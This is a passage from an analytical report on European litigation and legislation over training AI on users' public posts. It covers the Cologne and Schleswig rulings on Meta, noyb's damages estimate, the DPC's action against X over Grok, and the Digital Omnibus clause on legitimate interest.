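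The Cologne court had the most difficulty with sensitive data. Article 9's ban on processing such data has an exception for information that users have made public about themselves, such as their own health information, but not for what they publish about others. The Court of Justice had also held that the ban covers a dataset collected as a whole if it contains even one sensitive item, whatever the company's purpose, unless an exception applies. The Cologne court avoided this result by relying on a 2019 judgment about search engines, under which the operator has to comply with the ban only after the person concerned asks for removal. It applied the same approach to AI training and argued that a literal reading of the ban would make such training impossible, contrary to the aims of the EU's AI Act.

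The analogy is weak because a search engine can remove a link on request, whereas the court accepted that data can be removed from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta said at the hearing that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. The judges knew that their interpretation was open to challenge, and said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice, which they could not do in interim proceedings.

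Verbraucherzentrale NRW had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining them, because Meta was not linking data about the same person.

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) welcomed the ruling for providing "much-needed legal certainty". Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the ruling "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Freshfields overstates the certainty, because the court made only a summary assessment in a case that lasted 11 days.

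Pesch also criticised the procedure. Two people who attended the hearing told her that the judges had leaned towards the opposite conclusion on the Digital Markets Act and had suggested delaying the training by two or three months. They also said the court had indicated it would probably have to follow the DPC, which had published a short statement the night before. One attendee was on the consumer group's side, but Pesch reported that the two accounts matched.

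At the hearing, Hamburg's data protection authority had expressed serious concerns and announced an urgency procedure of the kind noyb had requested a year earlier. On 27 May, the day Meta started training, the authority dropped the plan, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

A second German case ended without a decision on the main question. The Dutch foundation SOMI applied for an interim injunction on 27 June, but the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. The court found that SOMI had known enough since April to apply before the training began. SOMI argued that the scope of the plan had become clear only at the Cologne hearing. Pesch finds the ruling unconvincing because SOMI was challenging training already under way, while the Cologne case had concerned a future act.

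Since Meta admitted a small chance that its model could output personal data, the judges in Schleswig considered it certain that the model and its training data contained such data, which helps Meta's critics. But their decision leaves little time for anyone seeking an interim injunction in Germany. An organisation has to apply while the company's plans may still be vague, or risk losing because it waited for details. A full lawsuit does not have to be filed as quickly.

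### The €200 billion estimate

In its announcement of the letter to Meta, noyb also estimated what a damages action could cost the company. It multiplied €500 in non-material damages, meaning compensation for harm other than financial loss, by the roughly 400 million people in Europe who use Meta's services each month:

€500 × 400,000,000 = €200,000,000,000

The arithmetic is correct, but to reach that figure a court would first have to find that the training was unlawful, which the Cologne court did not. It would then need evidence of damage, because the Court of Justice has held that a GDPR breach does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. Losing control of one's data can count as damage, but Meta would answer that these posts were already public, and that many of the 400 million users had objected or had never posted anything publicly.

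The amount per person is also uncertain. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control over personal data alone. At that rate, noyb's total would fall to €40 billion.

The €200 billion figure assumes that everyone takes part. Under the EU's collective redress rules, people who live outside the country where the case is heard must opt in to a damages action. If 100,000 people joined and each received €500, Meta would owe €50 million. The €200 billion is therefore best understood as a theoretical maximum at €500 per person, and a way to pressure Meta to settle.

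noyb does not appear to have sued Meta over AI training by December 2026. Its review of the previous year, noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, published on 13 October 2026, mentions the cease-and-desist letter but no lawsuit, and describes the CRIF project as its first collective redress case. noyb also says there that its work on the Digital Omnibus, the proposed changes to EU digital law, has limited its resources for other matters. The Cologne ruling may have made a case against Meta look riskier as well, although noyb could sue in another country.

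### X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, gave its users less warning than Meta did. In May 2024 it began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users learned of this only in late July, when a post about the default setting went viral. Pesch credits Meta with giving people more control than its competitors did, because it at least announced its plan and offered an objection form before starting.

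In X's case, the DPC acted before noyb. In early August it asked Ireland's High Court to suspend or restrict the processing, and on 8 August X agreed to stop using the European posts that it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August. noyb filed complaints in nine countries on 12 August. Fortune listed Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and the ninth was Poland.

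noyb thought that the DPC was dealing with side issues. The court action focused on safeguards and on X's failure to cooperate, whereas noyb wanted a ruling on whether X could train on users' posts without consent at all. It also said that nobody knew what had happened to the European data already in the system. It therefore called for a "full investigation" and again requested urgency procedures.

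On 4 September X agreed to make its undertaking permanent, and the DPC ended the court case. This gave users a quick and concrete result, which none of noyb's AI complaints had achieved. But noyb's criticism was fair, because the undertaking covered less than three months of processing and the High Court did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis, since the parties settled. The DPC left that question to the EDPB and requested *Opinion 28/2024* the same day.

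In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok, including whether the processing was lawful and transparent. The inquiry is much closer to what noyb had requested, though it is unclear how far the complaints influenced the decision to open it. The DPC issued final decisions in four large-scale inquiries in 2025, none of which concerned X.

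## The proposal to relax the GDPR for AI

No authority or high court has made a final decision on whether Meta or X could train AI on people's posts without consent, and EU lawmakers may change the rules for future training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One clause would amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must both agree to the clause.

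The Commission wants to cut compliance costs and make more data available to European businesses. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the advertised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. The Commission also says the changes preserve existing protections, which noyb disputes.

### What would change

According to *AI Act Amendments*, a guide by the software vendor SealMetrics, the Commission's clause, Article 88c, covers processing that is necessary for a company's interests "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system". National governments approved their own version, now called Article 88bis, on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, dated the same day). The last column of the table follows Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

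| | Present GDPR | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interest is possible, case by case | The law names legitimate interest as a possible basis, unless another law requires consent | The law names legitimate interest as a possible basis |
| Balancing test | Required by Article 6(1)(f) | Required, and repeated in the new clause | Still required, because the clause refers to Article 6(1)(f) |
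| Right to object | People must give reasons relating to their situation, and the company can sometimes refuse | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data | Banned unless an exception in Article 9 applies | New exception for data left in AI training sets or models | New exception for data that a company collects only incidentally |
| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Depends on whether the company holding the data can identify the person | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

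noyb reads the Council's version very differently. In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, the group said that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and that the law would assume an "overriding" legitimate interest.

Cornelißen's reading is more convincing. Article 6(1)(f) contains both the permission and the balancing test that limits it, so a clause that relies on this provision also includes the test unless it provides otherwise. Rudl (2026) also reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6 remains the legal basis. Elsewhere in its statement, noyb itself says only that companies' interests would "generally" or "typically" prevail.

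But noyb's concern would remain even if the balancing test survived. Courts could read the clause as settling only that developing AI is a legitimate interest, which Meta could probably show already, or as a signal that this interest usually outweighs people's rights. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's version could create a presumption in favour of large-scale data reuse. Such a presumption would make it harder for a complainant to win under the balancing test.

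The Council's version of the right to object seems to give people less than the Commission's. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, whereas the Council refers to Article 21, which lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. noyb says that this reference adds nothing, which is true whenever a company relies on legitimate interest, because the right already applies there. It could add something where a company relies on a contract with the user, which Article 21 does not currently cover. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that neither version solves the problem of objections that come after training.

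### Sensitive data and pseudonyms

The exception for sensitive data may matter more to developers than the clause on legitimate interest. It would give companies a much firmer basis than the search-engine analogy the Cologne court relied on. Companies could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the AI's answers and away from third parties.

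It is unclear what counts as "incidental". Meta does not seek out posts about illnesses, but it knows that a collection of public posts from millions of people will contain them. An earlier Council draft, from May 2026, excluded data that users enter in prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. That exclusion would affect Meta, which also trains on people's conversations with its AI.

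The change to the definition of personal data would have reached far beyond AI. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises patient records by replacing names with codes, then gives the records to a developer. The hospital can still link each code to a patient, but the developer may be unable to. If it can't, the records would not be personal data for that developer under the Commission's definition, so the GDPR would not apply to its use of them.

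The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but restored part of the proposed change in a new Article 25a. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. They would become personal again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR.

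The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in February 2026. They opposed the new definition of personal data, which they said would narrow the concept further than the Court of Justice has, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. They saw no need for the AI clause. If lawmakers keep it, they want clearer rules on the balancing assessment and the right to object, and more transparency, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, an IAPP presentation. They also asked lawmakers to clarify the scope of the exception for sensitive data.

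The regulators' position is less hostile than noyb's. They had already accepted in *Opinion 28/2024* that legitimate interest can cover AI training, so for them the clause is mostly unnecessary. noyb has argued since 2024 that Meta needs consent, and the clause would make that argument much harder to maintain.

### How the clause returned

For much of 2026, Article 88c appeared to have failed. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a Council compromise text rejected it. *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that a draft of 21 May restored some language on legitimate interest. This language was in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rules.

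Some governments and much of the industry wanted more. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) in June, Denmark said it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c. In September, industry groups argued in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty and could lead countries to interpret the law differently.

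Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July. On 21 September noyb published a leaked Irish draft that put the clause back into the main text, and called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. EU governments approved their position a month later.

noyb said that this happened "with the support of Germany", which is misleading about the vote. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, Rudl reported. But Germany's objections concerned matters such as cookie rules and trade secrets, and on AI it wanted to go further. According to noyb's account in trend's *Datenschützer Schrems warnt vor EU-Plänen* (2026), a German position paper called for largely abolishing people's rights to information and correction where AI systems are concerned. Authorities would then no longer have to handle complaints about those rights. A change like that would hit noyb's OpenAI complaints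 directly.

The Parliament expects to adopt a position in February 2027. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves GDPR safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments. noyb says that much of the centre-right European People's Party supports the AI clause, while centre-left members and many on the right oppose weakening data protection.

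noyb has tried to influence the vote by grading members on their amendments, an exercise it announced in noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Greens, Social Democrats and Left have positive privacy scores, but noyb chose the criteria, so the ranking is better evidence of its own priorities than of how the Parliament will vote. After the Parliament decides, it still has to negotiate a final text with the Council. noyb's suggestion that the law could pass early in 2027 therefore looks optimistic, or from its point of view pessimistic.

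### How well do noyb's objections hold up?

noyb's claim that companies could do "basically anything" with personal data goes too far. Processing would still have to be necessary, and Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's version, notes that duties such as transparency and data minimisation would continue to apply. Data minimisation means using no more personal data than a purpose requires. The accuracy principle would also remain.

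noyb is on firmer ground about the clause's breadth. Most of the debate has been about training, but the clause also covers the operation of AI. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include many tools that rank, recommend or predict. A credit agency that scores people with machine learning might therefore invoke the clause, while a competitor using a simple formula could not. It is hard to see why the first agency should have the easier legal position, since its method may well be more intrusive and harder to explain.

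noyb's complaint about the procedure is also largely justified. noyb says the Commission justified using a fast-track procedure, without assessing the effects on fundamental rights, by calling the changes minor. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) also reports that the Commission made no comprehensive impact assessment. A rule on how AI companies may use nearly everyone's data is not a minor change, even if it mostly confirms what regulators already accept.

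### Does the GDPR hold back European AI?

Supporters of the proposal argue more broadly that strict privacy enforcement makes Europe a bad place to build AI, a criticism that also applies to noyb. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness argued that limits on storing and processing data raise costs and hinder the creation of large training datasets. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that legal uncertainty has "hindered European AI development" and that Article 88c would remove much of that uncertainty. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) also criticizes uncertainty, fragmented national enforcement and the burden on start-ups.

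*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) estimates that the GDPR acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data for EU firms. The paper uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR took effect. EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the US firms.

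*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half afterwards.

Both studies support the claim that the GDPR is expensive for firms, but neither measures its effect on generative AI. Their data mostly predate the chatbot boom. Some of the reduction in stored data is also what the law was meant to achieve, such as when a firm deletes customer records it never needed. Neither study isolates the effect of uncertainty about legitimate interest, which Article 88c is supposed to fix.

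In June 2024, when the Irish DPC asked Meta to postpone training, the company said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data it would be a "second-rate experience". Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US debut. The company said at the launch that it had not trained the model behind the assistant on EU users' data, so the product evidently did not depend on that training.

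noyb replies that most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones, and that relaxing the law would therefore mainly help companies such as Google and Meta. The gap in resources is certainly large. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, which was ahead of every EU country. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset of 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. That left about 10% for the rest of the world, including the whole EU.

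These figures make it unlikely that data protection law is the main reason Europe is behind, but its rules may be part of the reason investors put less money there. noyb also overlooks start-ups that train on text from the web. They have no stock of user data to exploit, but they need a legal basis as much as Meta does and can less easily afford a long dispute about it. Even so, a company with two decades of posts from hundreds of millions of people would gain far more from the clause in absolute terms.

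It is harder still to blame noyb in particular, because its AI complaints have not yet led to a ban or a fine, and the Irish DPC was already in talks with Meta before noyb complained. The legal uncertainty that industry dislikes comes at least as much from authorities that leave questions open for years as from noyb. Truth on the Market, a law-and-economics blog, argued in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that changing the GDPR's text without reforming its enforcement would achieve too little. noyb would probably agree with the blog on this point, though it would disagree on most others.

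### What adoption would do to the pending cases

New EU rules normally apply only to conduct after they take effect, so the Irish DPC would still have to judge X's training in 2024, and Meta's in 2025, under the current GDPR. The companies would surely argue that the new clause only confirms what the law always allowed. noyb could reply that lawmakers would not have needed a new exception for sensitive data if the old law had already allowed its use.

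For future training, noyb would lose much of its argument that companies must ask for consent. It could still dispute the balance of interests in individual cases, such as those involving old posts or people who never had an account. On sensitive data, where the Cologne judgment is weakest, noyb would have to argue about the meaning of "incidental". An injunction against future training would also be harder to get, since the court would apply the new law.

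The proposal would affect the OpenAI complaints much less because they concern accuracy and access, not the legal basis for training. The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive, but Schrems's request for his own data doesn't seem to be either.

### A challenge under the EU Charter

noyb hopes that the Court of Justice will annul the law if it passes. It points to the court's 2014 decision to strike down an EU data retention law that had required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications. Such a challenge would rest on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the protection of personal data. Any limit on that right must respect its essence and be necessary and proportionate.

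noyb could hardly bring this case directly. Private parties can challenge an EU law at the EU courts only under narrow conditions, which a rule for the whole population would rarely meet. A national government could do so, but Germany is an unlikely candidate given what it wants on AI. noyb would more realistically bring a complaint or lawsuit against a company that relied on the clause, and ask a national court to refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice. Schrems brought down Safe Harbor by a similar route, which began with a complaint to the Irish regulator in 2013 and ended in 2015.

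Article 8 allows processing based on consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law", so noyb would have to show that this particular basis is disproportionate. The missing impact assessment could help noyb. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled part of an EU transport law because the Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate.

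The balancing test would probably decide the outcome. If the full test survives, the court can interpret the clause in line with the Charter and has little reason to annul it. But the clause would then give companies little they lack today, as *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a German legal commentary, argued about the Commission's version. If the clause instead lets AI companies' interests prevail almost automatically, it would help them much more but be much easier for noyb to challenge.
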